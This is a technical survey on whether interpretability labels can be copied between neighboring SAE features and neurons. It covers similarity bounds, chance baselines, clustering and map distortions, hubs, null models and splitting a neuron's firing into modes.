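We can see this by shuffling all the tokens and noting the first one on which each unit fires and the first one to which the label applies. A and B have the same first token exactly when the earliest token in their combined set belongs to both, which happens with probability j. Their first tokens therefore differ with probability 1 − j. Similarly, B's first token differs from the label's with probability 1 − q. A's first token can differ from the label's only if at least one of these mismatches occurs, so this has probability at most (1 − j) + (1 − q).

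Mathematicians have published many proofs of this inequality since 1971. *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026) examines how far it extends beyond ordinary sets. Kosub (2016) gives two short proofs in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*. His result also covers a version that takes activation strength into account by summing the smaller of the two activations at every token and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. This version suits SAE features because their activations are never negative.

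If two units each have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.8 with a third, their overlap with each other is at least 0.6. If both overlaps are at least 0.7, the guarantee falls to 0.4. These guarantees are higher than those for correlation at the same values, but a given Jaccard value is harder to reach. For example, if two rare units fire equally often and have a Jaccard overlap of 0.8, each fires on 89% of the other's tokens, so their correlation is about 0.89.

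In Zhang and Wang's near-duplicate pairs, each feature fires on at least 80% of the other's tokens, so their Jaccard overlap is at least 0.67. If a label has an overlap of 0.8 with one feature in such a pair, it must have an overlap of at least 0.47 with the other. For many of the other pairs with a high decoder cosine, the limit gives no guarantee.

### Chains of neighbors

Researchers sometimes pass a label from neighbor to neighbor, and each step adds another angle. Suppose the label scores 0.8 on the first unit and each unit correlates at 0.95 with the next. The lowest possible score is 0.57 after one step, 0.29 after two and slightly below zero after three. The product estimate falls more slowly, to 0.69 after three steps. The minimum Jaccard overlap also falls more slowly. With the same starting numbers, it drops by 0.05 per step, to 0.65 after three.

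Even a chain with much stronger links guarantees little about how well a label fits at the other end. Balcells and colleagues traced a feature related to panic through the first six layers of GPT-2, with correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 between successive layers. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 0.92 for the correlation between the first and last features, but they guarantee only that it is at least 0.64. A label that scored 0.8 at one end could still score as little as 0.06 at the other. A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the correlation between the first and last features directly, which takes no more work than measuring one link.

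### When one unit fires only where the other does

Suppose A fires on 10,000 tokens about animals, B fires on the 2,000 of them that are about dogs, and their labels, "animals" and "dogs", are perfect. As before, "animals" is true of B but too broad, and "dogs" is wrong for 8,000 of the tokens A fires on.

A correlation score can't show this difference. "Animals" as a prediction of B's firing and "dogs" as a prediction of A's both score 0.45, because each compares the same two sets of tokens. The broad label predicts firing on 8,000 tokens where B is silent, and the narrow one misses 8,000 tokens where A fires. The broad label is usable as a true statement about what B responds to, but it is a poor predictor of when B fires.

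Several broad labels can together come close to a narrow one. Balcells and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature for mentions of lamb. When it fired, two features in the previous layer, one for sheep and other animals and one for the word "Lamb", were each active at least 99.9% of the time, so both were active together at least 99.8% of the time. Combining their labels gives a good description of the lamb feature. But the shortfalls from 100% add up, and Balcells and colleagues warn that accuracy drops quickly as the number of such features grows.

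Their example in the opposite direction is a feature for the word "Life". It fires almost every time an earlier feature for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life" does. Copying the earlier feature's label would wrongly limit the "Life" feature to a few names.

The one-directional inference can also fail when containment is only approximate. Suppose feature B fires on 2,000 tokens of the word "dog", and the animal feature A fires on all of them except the 100 that are part of "hot dog". A is then active on 95% of B's tokens. If a third feature, C, fires only on those 100 tokens, B always fires when C does, but A never fires when C does, because C covers exactly the cases where B fires without A.

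The broad label's mistakes can also be concentrated among the tokens on which B fires. If A fires on 10,000 tokens and the label "animals" fits 90% of them, the 1,000 it doesn't fit could include half of the tokens on which B fires.

### How close a neighbor is by chance

It helps to know how close a unit's nearest neighbor would be if all the directions were random. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, showed that in a space with many dimensions, d, the cosines between random directions are close to normally distributed around zero, with a variance of about 1/d. For the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, the standard deviation is 0.044. The nearest of n random directions then has a cosine of about

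√(2 ln(n) / d)

For a dictionary of 8,192 features in 512 dimensions, this approximation gives 0.19, slightly above the true figure of about 0.17. For 16,384 features in 1,024 dimensions, as in the dictionaries Lim and colleagues trained on the larger Pythia-410M, it gives 0.14. The number of dimensions affects the result much more than the number of features, which enters only through its logarithm.

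A researcher searching the whole dictionary for its most similar pair needs a higher similarity threshold. A dictionary of 8,192 features has about 34 million pairs, and the closest pair has a cosine of about √(4 ln(n) / d), or 0.27, according to the results of Cai and colleagues.

These figures assume that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. If a dictionary's directions mostly lay within 50 dimensions, chance alone would give a typical feature a neighbor with a cosine of about 0.5. Comparing a dictionary with random directions from the whole space can therefore make its neighbors look more meaningful than they are.

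*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve equations from physics, reports a chance level of this kind. It matches features between SAEs trained from different random starts and compares their average cosine with that of two random dictionaries of the same size. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their dictionaries before matching it with another, which preserved all the angles within the dictionary but destroyed any correspondence between the two. After the rotation, no feature had a match that reached a cosine of 0.7, their threshold for treating two features as the same.

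Two features can be far more similar than chance would predict and still point in mostly different directions. In 512 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is nearly seven standard deviations from zero, so two features chosen in advance would almost never reach it by chance. But at that cosine, only 9% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

### How many firings it takes

Firing records can correlate by chance, which can make a feature's nearest neighbors misleading when features fire rarely. Suppose every feature in a GPT-2 dictionary of 24,576 fires independently on 100 of 10 million tokens. Any two features will probably never fire together, but a given feature will share one token with about 25 others by chance. Its correlation with each of these will be about 0.01, and its correlation with the rest will be zero or just below. If the feature isn't truly related to any others, its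 nearest neighbors will be these chance matches.

Balcells and colleagues found that most of the feature pairs they counted fired together on ten tokens or fewer, and they caution that correlations based on so few tokens might be spurious. How much a low count matters depends on how often each feature fires in total. If two features each fire 50,000 times and share ten tokens, they are clearly different. If they each fire 12 times and share ten, they may be nearly identical, but there is little evidence to go on.

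Uncertainty in r also makes the label's guaranteed score uncertain. Suppose A and B each fire on 20 tokens and share 18, so r is about 0.9. A 95% confidence interval for the shared fraction runs from 0.68 to 0.99. If the label scores 0.9 on B, its lowest possible score on A is 0.62 when r is 0.9, but only 0.30 when r is 0.68. With 100 firings and 90 shared, the interval narrows to 0.82 to 0.95. Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in their 1.31 million test tokens.

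These intervals treat every firing as separate evidence, but firings often come in bursts. If an article repeats a name thirty times, two features that respond to the name will share thirty tokens, although the researcher has seen them agree in only one article. The number of documents in which both features fire is a better measure of the evidence.

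## Turning similarities into clusters and maps

A large dictionary has far more pairwise similarities than anyone can read, so researchers reduce them to clusters or a two-dimensional map, then guess what a unit means from the labels around it. This makes the inference less reliable, because they may label a unit based on another that it barely resembles if both are in the same cluster or part of the map.

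Researchers usually turn the table of similarities into a graph, then run one algorithm to divide the graph into clusters and another to place the units on a two-dimensional map. Each step discards information and depends on settings that someone has to choose.

### From a table to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, here the units, with links between some of them. The simplest way to make one is to link every pair whose similarity is above a cut-off. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) links two neurons if the correlation between their activations over 1,000 contexts is above 0.1 or below −0.1. For unrelated neurons and independent contexts, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so only a small fraction of pairs would pass by chance. But 4,096 neurons form 8.4 million pairs, so about 13,000 pairs would be linked even if all the neurons were unrelated. A higher cut-off removes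 most of these chance links, but it also isolates units that are only moderately similar to the units they are related to.

The main alternative is a k-nearest-neighbor graph, which links each unit to the k units most similar to it. With k = 12, a dictionary of 16,384 features keeps at most 197,000 links, or about 0.15% of its pairs. Unlike a cut-off, this never leaves a unit without links, but the relation can be one-sided: B may be among A's 12 nearest units while A is not among B's, because at least 12 other units are closer to B. The researcher must decide whether one direction is enough for a link, and whether links should carry weights. Without weights, a neighbor with a cosine of 0.9 counts the same as one with a cosine of 0.2.

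### From a graph to clusters

Community detection divides a graph into groups that have more links inside them than chance would produce. Two common algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, usually do this by searching for the division with the highest modularity:

Q = Σ [L_c / m − γ(K_c / 2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. L_c is the number of links inside group c, m is the number of links in the whole graph, and K_c is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if all link ends were joined at random. The researcher sets the resolution, γ, and higher values give smaller groups.

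Suppose four features respond to Spanish text and four to French. Each feature is linked to the other three for its own language and to one for the other language, for 16 links in total. If γ is between 0.5 and 2, the best division is a Spanish cluster and a French one. Below 0.5, all eight features form a single cluster, which a researcher might label "Romance languages". Above 2, each feature is its own cluster. The similarities are the same in all three cases, so a cluster's borders depend partly on the choice of γ.

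The algorithms also involve chance, since the result can depend on the order in which they visit the nodes. *No Clustering, No Routing* describes running Louvain 100 times with different random seeds and keeping the division with the highest modularity. This gives a better division, but someone who wants to copy a label from one unit to another would learn more from how often the two landed in the same cluster across the 100 runs.

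Spectral clustering computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses them as coordinates in which well-connected nodes lie close together, and then groups the nodes by distance. The researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance, and the algorithm returns that number even if the data have no clusters.

### From a graph to a picture

The two most popular methods for drawing maps are t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE first converts distances into probabilities. For unit i, the weight of unit j as a neighbor is

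pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The researcher sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbors to count for each unit, and the algorithm adjusts each unit's σᵢ to match it. The algorithm then moves points on the page until probabilities computed from their positions resemble the original ones. UMAP builds a k-nearest-neighbor graph and searches for a layout with a similar neighbor graph.

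Both methods mainly preserve which units are near each other, and a flat page can show little else. In 512 dimensions, 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another and therefore equally far apart, but only three points on a page can be.

A map can also make weak clusters look strong. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same t-SNE picture can come from strongly separated groups or from groups with almost no separation. This is because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the formula's numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the probabilities don't change. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the probabilities either, because σᵢ adjusts.

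This matters for decoder directions. If they have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine. Suppose 200 features form two equal groups, with a cosine of 0.8 between features in the same group and 0 between features in different groups. The squared distances are 0.4 and 2. If the cosine within groups were only 0.08, the squared distances would be 1.84 and 2, each a tenth of the original value plus 1.8. t-SNE would therefore draw the same two clusters in both cases, even though features in the same cluster are nearly at right angles to each other in the second.

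Nearly identical sets of distances can also produce strikingly different pictures. Bergam and colleagues showed this by starting with 200 points that were all equally far apart and making carefully chosen changes of about 1% to the squared distances. Large dictionaries may be vulnerable to this because most of their decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, and so nearly the same distance apart.

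In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such maps, along with earlier tests of the methods. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbors and clusters, but not for comparing the distances between clusters or how tightly packed they are. Researchers often make these comparisons anyway, as *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found. On Bricken and colleagues' map, the grouping of the Arabic features is some evidence that their directions are close, but the width of the gap between them and the base64 features is not evidence of how far apart the two groups' directions are.

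Jeon and colleagues count outlier detection among the tasks that t-SNE suits, but Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't draw one point far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. A unit that isn't similar to any other may therefore appear in the middle of a labeled group, and the only way to notice is to check its similarities in the original table.

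de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, defend maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means. They add that clustering gets less criticism but may distort the data more, since it forces every point into a discrete category. A feature that is halfway between two clusters looks halfway on a good map, but a list of clusters puts it in one or the other.

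### Hubs

Some units are neighbors of very many others. The obvious candidates are features that fire on almost every token, since Bhalla and colleagues note that these co-activate with everything and dominate raw co-activation counts. In a graph, such a hub puts any two features within two steps of each other. If the hub has a label, a researcher who copies labels from nearest neighbors will give that label to many features.

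Hubs can also arise from geometry alone. Suppose every decoder direction in a dictionary of 8,192 features has a cosine of 0.3 with one shared direction and is otherwise random. In 512 dimensions, a typical feature would have a cosine of about 0.25 with its nearest neighbor. A feature pointing exactly along the shared direction would have a cosine of 0.3 with all the others, so it would be the nearest neighbor of almost every other feature. Subtracting the average direction from every feature before comparing them largely removes this effect.

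Bergam and colleagues showed that a single hub can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. They took two high-dimensional clusters that t-SNE separated clearly and added one point at the mean of the data. In high dimensions, the mean is closer to every point than the points are to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbor of all the others.

A simple precaution is to count how often each unit appears in other units' lists of k nearest neighbors. The average count is always k, so a unit that appears in a thousand lists when k is 12 is a hub and a poor source of labels. Keeping only mutual links also helps, because a hub has only k nearest neighbors of its own and can therefore keep at most k links.

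### What the early dictionary studies found

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a graph to look for families of features. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole abstract. They kept only features whose labels accurately predicted when they fired. For each pair of features, they divided the number of abstracts on which both fired by the number on which one of them fired, and dropped values below 0.1.

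From the remaining links they built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features as strongly as possible without forming loops. They then turned each link into an arrow from the more frequent feature to the rarer one and defined a family as all the features reachable from a starting feature. Because a tree leaves out many real links, they removed the parent features and repeated the process to find overlapping families, for three rounds in all.

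The median family had five to seven features. One astronomy family about machine learning includes features for Gaussian processes, regression analysis and generative adversarial networks. Depending on the dictionary, between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family whose shared description predicted firing well. In most dictionaries, parents fired with their children much more often than the children fired with each other. The parent's label is therefore broadly true of a child, but a label copied from one child to another would usually predict the wrong abstracts. O'Neill and colleagues found that their lowest-scoring families were mostly spurious.

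They then reordered the decoder weight matrix in two ways to bring similar features together, but found no meaningful clusters. This fits the earlier point that an SAE gains little from giving similar directions to features that fire together. A map built from decoder cosine could therefore easily have missed the families.

O'Neill and colleagues matched features between dictionaries of different sizes by decoder cosine similarity. One group consisted of features for Luminous Blue Variables (a type of star), Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models (a family of cosmological models) and Lyman Break Galaxies. The researchers suggest the three may have been matched only because their abbreviations, LBV, LTB and LBG, look alike. A language model naming the cluster might label it "astronomical objects and models" even if the abbreviations were the reason for the match.

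Li, Michaud and colleagues found a relationship between features' firing and their decoder geometry. They counted which features fired in the same 256-token blocks, then used spectral clustering on those counts to divide about 16,000 Gemma-2-2B features into two or three "lobes". When they divided the features into two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other mostly on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

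To check whether these lobes corresponded to regions of decoder space, they clustered the features again by decoder cosine and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Of the five co-occurrence measures (simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi), phi agreed best with the geometry, though the code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average after shuffling the labels of the cosine clusters, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its average with random directions.

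Given those numbers, the relationship is real, but it could still be weak, because with thousands of features even a weak relationship is many standard deviations from zero. The result is also compatible with the negative finding of O'Neill and colleagues, who were looking for separate blocks. A classifier can succeed without such blocks if code features tend to lie toward one end of a continuous cloud. A lobe also contains thousands of features, so knowing which lobe a feature is in helps little in labeling it.

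Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, changed the measure of distance instead. The image model InceptionV1 has many features that detect the same shape at different angles, such as curves. Ordinary cosine can treat these as unrelated. Gorton trained a dictionary on the model's activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image, so that every feature has a block of decoder weights for each version. Turning a feature then amounts to reordering its blocks. The similarity of two features is the highest cosine between one of them and any turned or mirrored version of the other:

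Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ))

On a UMAP map built from this measure, the features formed distinct groups that largely matched families researchers had already proposed for that layer. An ordinary SAE with ordinary cosine similarity gave much less distinct groups. The comparison changed both the dictionary and the measure, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye. The measure is designed to ignore orientation, so a label such as "curve detector" can be right for a whole cluster even when its members respond to curves at quite different angles.

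### Later tests

Work from 2026 has mostly supported the view that decoder cosine is a poor basis for clusters. Bhalla and colleagues found that Ising couplings and conditional co-activation did better than decoder cosine and Pearson correlation, but their comparison covered only nine features of Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colors, days and temperature. They also ran the Ising method on a whole dictionary without specifying what to look for, and it recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Even so, they describe recovering groups after training as possible but unreliable.

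Dictionary size also affects which features a map places together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the decoder directions of 22 features that detect words starting with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter. The median cosine between them is 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The features are just as related in the larger dictionary, but a map built from decoder cosine would have little basis for grouping them.

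More elaborate similarity measures are not always better. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon and Magarinos-Docampo (2026) represented each GPT-2 feature as a small graph of the tokens that appear together near its strong activations, then clustered features with similar graphs. This recovered groups for punctuation, scripts and code that clustering by decoder cosine missed. But clustering by token counts gave purer clusters overall, where an average of 85% of features belonged to their cluster's main category. The comparison may favor token counts because categories such as "mostly punctuation" are defined by tokens.

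### What a cluster has to beat

Clustering algorithms and maps produce groups from almost any input, so researchers compare the results with a null model, a version of the data without the structure of interest. Null models differ in what they remove, so a cluster may be distinguishable from the results of one but not another.

The most common baseline randomizes where each feature fires but keeps the number of times it fires. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells, links two features only if this shuffling would produce pointwise mutual information as high as theirs less than once in a thousand times. It then clusters the linked features with the Leiden algorithm at a resolution of 1.

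This test can be too easy to pass in ordinary text. A feature for curly brackets and one for the word "return" both fire mainly in code, so they will pass even if they never fire on the same token. To check for a closer relationship, a researcher can shuffle each feature's firings only within documents. Any overlap beyond what remains after shuffling can't come just from the features firing in the same documents.

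A shuffled graph can test whether hubs, the nodes with many links, explain a cluster's density. Rewiring swaps the ends of links at random but keeps the number of links at each node, so hubs remain hubs. If the cluster is just as dense after rewiring, the hubs explain it. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes a series of such controls, from simple shuffling to rewiring and matching genes by how strongly their activity correlates, and calls the choice of null model one of the study's most consequential decisions.

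For decoder geometry, the natural null model is a random dictionary, which has the chance cosines described earlier. The random rotation that Lim and colleagues used would not work as a null model here, because it would leave every cluster within a dictionary unchanged.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with random, fixed decoder directions, so any closeness between those directions was due to chance. A second version let the directions move but required a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder instead. Across these baselines, interpretability scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs (0.87 compared with 0.90). Two neighboring features can therefore both have labels that score well even if their closeness is meaningless.

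The version with limited movement is a weaker null model for neighbors than the fully fixed decoder, which is the only one that rules out learned neighbors. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so two directions that start at right angles could turn toward each other and end up with a cosine of 0.96.

### Features from an untrained transformer

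Researchers can also randomize the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. They labeled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but were further apart in small models. When they replaced each token's input with new random noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to every set of labels.

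The random models retain the structure of the text. If a token always enters the model as the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature that fires on that token, whatever the weights do to the vector afterward. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract ideas.

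Features like these could still form convincing clusters. Those for "def", "return" and curly brackets would all fire in code, even in a transformer that had learned nothing about programming, so clustering features by their co-occurrence in 256-token blocks could well produce a code cluster. Li, Michaud and colleagues randomized the cluster labels and the decoder directions but not the language model, so their null models do not rule out this explanation for the lobes themselves. A direct test would run the whole procedure on a random transformer and compare its clusters with those from the trained model.

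How much this matters depends on what the label is for. If a feature in a random transformer fires on "return", the label "the word 'return'" is correct and may help predict when a similar feature fires. But a tidy cluster of code features would not be evidence that the model has a concept of code.

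## Evidence from clusters of neurons

Researchers grouped neurons by activation similarity years before sparse autoencoders came into use. The main studies date from 2015 to 2024 and cover networks that are small by today's standards, so their percentages may not hold for current models. The studies are still useful evidence of how well one neuron can stand in for another with similar activations.

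### Matching neurons between networks

To test whether neurons are natural units, researchers can train the same network several times from different random weights and look for the same neurons in each copy. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this in *Convergent Learning* with four copies of an image classifier modeled on AlexNet. For each unit in one copy, they searched the same layer of another copy for the unit whose activations correlated best with its own over a large set of photographs.

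The four copies were almost equally accurate, but their units often differed. In the first layer, some units had a nearly perfect counterpart, while 17% had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Using mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, made little difference, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

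A unit without a good match in the other copy sometimes corresponded to a small group of units there. In the second layer, a weighted sum of, on average, 2.5 units from one copy predicted a unit in the other almost as well as the whole layer did. In such cases, copying the closest unit's label would give only part of the meaning. In deeper layers, even the whole layer predicted poorly, for reasons that Li, Yosinski and colleagues did not fully understand.

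Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar search on five copies of GPT-2, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other copies and averaged the results. They then subtracted the same average computed after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference was more than 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in the small GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later applied the method at three points during training to see when such neurons appear and whether they last.

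Most of the universal neurons have a clear meaning. Some fire on a single word, some on a letter of the alphabet, and one fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Neurons for a single word often have near-duplicates in the same model, but some of these duplicates respond differently depending on whether the word stands alone, begins a longer word or falls in the middle of one. A label copied from one near-duplicate to another may therefore miss a difference between them.

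Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that near-duplicates might respond alike to common inputs but differ in which rare ones they respond to. This would barely lower their correlation. If two neurons share 10,000 firings and each has 500 more on an unrelated subject, they still correlate at 0.95. Very few of the near-duplicates had nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation. It also fits another, in which several neurons compute the same thing with independent errors and the model averages their outputs. The researchers add that the effect may be small.

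### Clusters of redundant neurons

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) clustered neurons in the language models BERT and XLNet to see how many each model could do without. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the vector that each layer passes to the next, whereas the GPT-2 study looked at hidden units inside layers. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations over about 44,000 tokens, and repeatedly merged the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their neurons.

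They then kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers on those neurons for tasks such as tagging parts of speech. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy. This suggests, but does not prove, that neurons in the same cluster mean the same thing.

But these figures come from a cut-off distance of 0.7, which allows clusters to include neurons that correlate at only about 0.3. At that level, a label must score above 0.95 on one neuron to guarantee a positive score on the other. Such loose clusters can still work for a classifier because it combines about 1,500 remaining BERT neurons, any of which can make up for what another lacks, while a copied label is based on only one neuron. The distance also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a cluster can contain neurons that respond in opposite ways to the same text.

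### Maps of image neurons

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) organizes the neurons of the image model InceptionV1 in two ways. It clusters neurons in the same layer if they respond to the same parts of the same images. It also places neurons close together on a two-dimensional map if they are often active on the same image, even in different parts of it. A neuron for dog faces and one for dog tails would therefore be neighbors on the map but shouldn't share a cluster. Someone labeling either neuron from its neighbors on the map can infer that it relates to dogs, but not which part of the dog it detects.

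The two groupings can also differ on a single neuron. One member of the "dog face" cluster lies far from the rest on the map, near neurons for "furry body" and "furry head". Park and colleagues wrote the labels by hand and report that people in a large evaluation found the clusters coherent. Seeing a common theme in a cluster is easier than writing a label that predicts when each of its neurons fires, so the evaluation is stronger evidence for a label's topic than for its details.

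Hidden neurons have no official labels to check against. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, got around this by testing similarity measures on the output units of image classifiers, where each unit's intended meaning is the name of its class. Their own measure, Extreme-Activation distance, uses only the images that activate a unit most. They divide the dataset into blocks and take unit i's strongest image from each. They average both units' activations over these images to get one vector, and over unit j's strongest images to get another:

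r₁ = (average of i on i's images, average of j on i's images)

r₂ = (average of i on j's images, average of j on j's images)

The distance between two vectors r₁ and r₂ is √((1 − cos(r₁, r₂)) / 2). It is 0 if they point the same way and 0.71 if they are at right angles. A second version uses the average activations of every unit in the layer, which gives vectors with more entries.

Across eight classifiers trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, this second version had an average correlation of 0.50 with distances in meaning between the class names, compared with 0.43 for ordinary Pearson correlation. Similarity in firing therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity of meaning, even when the labels are known and training pushes each unit toward its own class. This may be partly because classes can look alike without being related in meaning.

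Neighboring units can have other things in common. The units for "zebra" and "lionfish" are close because both animals have black and white stripes, and those for "broom" and "safe" are close because both respond to watermarks on photographs. Copying the label "broom" to the "safe" unit, or the reverse, would be wrong, but the images that activate both units show that they depend on watermarks, which neither label mentions.

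Bykov and colleagues also used the distances to search for units unlike the rest. They trained one classifier on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tested whether outlier detectors could pick out the digit units from the distances alone. The detectors averaged 0.90 with the pairwise Extreme-Activation distance and 0.80 with Pearson correlation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Pearson results ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 depending on the detector. An outlier like this has no suitable neighbor to take a label from, so a method that always copies the nearest label will mislabel it.

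### When one neuron has two roles

The Extreme-Activation distance can't account for a unit that detects several concepts, a weakness that Bykov and colleagues consider common to all such measures. For example, suppose that in a text of a million tokens, a law neuron fires on 600 tokens about law, a football neuron fires on 400 tokens about football, and a mixed neuron fires on all 1,000 of these tokens. Each neuron is either on or off.

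| Pair | Shared tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Law and mixed | 600 | 0.77 |
| Football and mixed | 400 | 0.63 |
| Law and football | 0 | 0.00 |

The mixed neuron is the nearest neighbor of both other neurons, although those two have nothing in common. If a researcher copies the label "law" to the mixed neuron, the label doesn't fit 400 of that neuron's 1,000 firings. If the researcher then copies the label from the mixed neuron to the football neuron, it is wrong every time the football neuron fires.

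Clustering doesn't solve this. The method that Dalvi and colleagues used would first join the law and mixed neurons, which are 0.23 apart. The football neuron's average distance from those two is 0.68, so a cut-off of 0.7 would put all three in one cluster.

The Extreme-Activation distance does even worse here. Suppose every neuron has an activation of 10 on its own subjects and 0 on everything else, and the mixed neuron's strongest examples are 60% law and 40% football. The pairwise distance from the mixed neuron is then 0.12 to the law neuron and 0.20 to the football neuron, but the law and football neurons are 0.71 apart. These distances violate the triangle inequality, because the path through the mixed neuron is only 0.32 long, less than half the direct distance. The guarantees that hold for chains of correlations therefore don't apply to this measure.

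If a neuron's neighbors are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with the neuron can't add up to more than 1. This limits how many close but unrelated neighbors it can have. It can have two at 0.71 or four at 0.5, but if one neighbor correlates with it at 0.9, the correlation of any neighbor unrelated to that one can't exceed 0.44. A very high correlation therefore makes a frequent second role unlikely, but a rare one is still possible, like the 500 extra firings in the earlier example.

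### Splitting a neuron's firing into modes

The natural remedy is to split the mixed neuron's firing before comparing it with anything. Its activations a can be written as

a = a₁ + a₂

where a₁ keeps the activations on law tokens and is zero elsewhere, and a₂ does the same for football. The first part correlates perfectly with the law neuron and the second with the football neuron, so each part can take its own label.

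The simplest way to split a neuron is by sign. Neurons in many current models can have large activations of either sign, and researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's two poles. Suppose a neuron's activation is +1 on 500 tokens about law, −1 on 500 tokens about football, and 0 on every other token in a large corpus. It correlates at 0.71 with a neuron that activates only on the law tokens and at −0.71 with one that activates only on the football tokens. A measure that ignores sign would treat these two as equally close neighbors, but comparing each pole separately would distinguish them.

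*NeurFlow* (2025), a method for image models, takes the visual features that activate each neuron most strongly, sorts them into semantic groups, and uses those groups to cluster neurons.

To separate a neuron's activations by mechanism, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drive the neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. They grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Two passages that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the neuron works the same way in both. They found that most neurons have a single mode or one mode that accounts for the vast majority of the neuron's causal effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A neuron for storms might be among its neighbors, but "storms" would describe only the rare mode.

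Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is a reason to compare neurons mainly on their strongest activations of either sign, at least when the label is meant to explain what the neuron does in the model.

Using modes to transfer labels can mislead, because almost any neighbor will match some mode if the neuron is split finely enough. If a researcher divided a dog neuron by breed, a poodle neuron would match one mode perfectly, although "poodles" is a poor label for the whole neuron. A researcher who copies a label to one mode should therefore report how much of the neuron's firing, or of its effect, that mode covers.

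### The 2026 case that most neurons have one main job

The more common two-role neurons are, the more often they spoil label transfer. For years, researchers thought most neurons were like this. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this view is wrong for modern models. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have a single main job, often with a few smaller, related ones. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and the audits left 2% to 4% unexplained. Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1, the model that Park and colleagues mapped, to flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change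 in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

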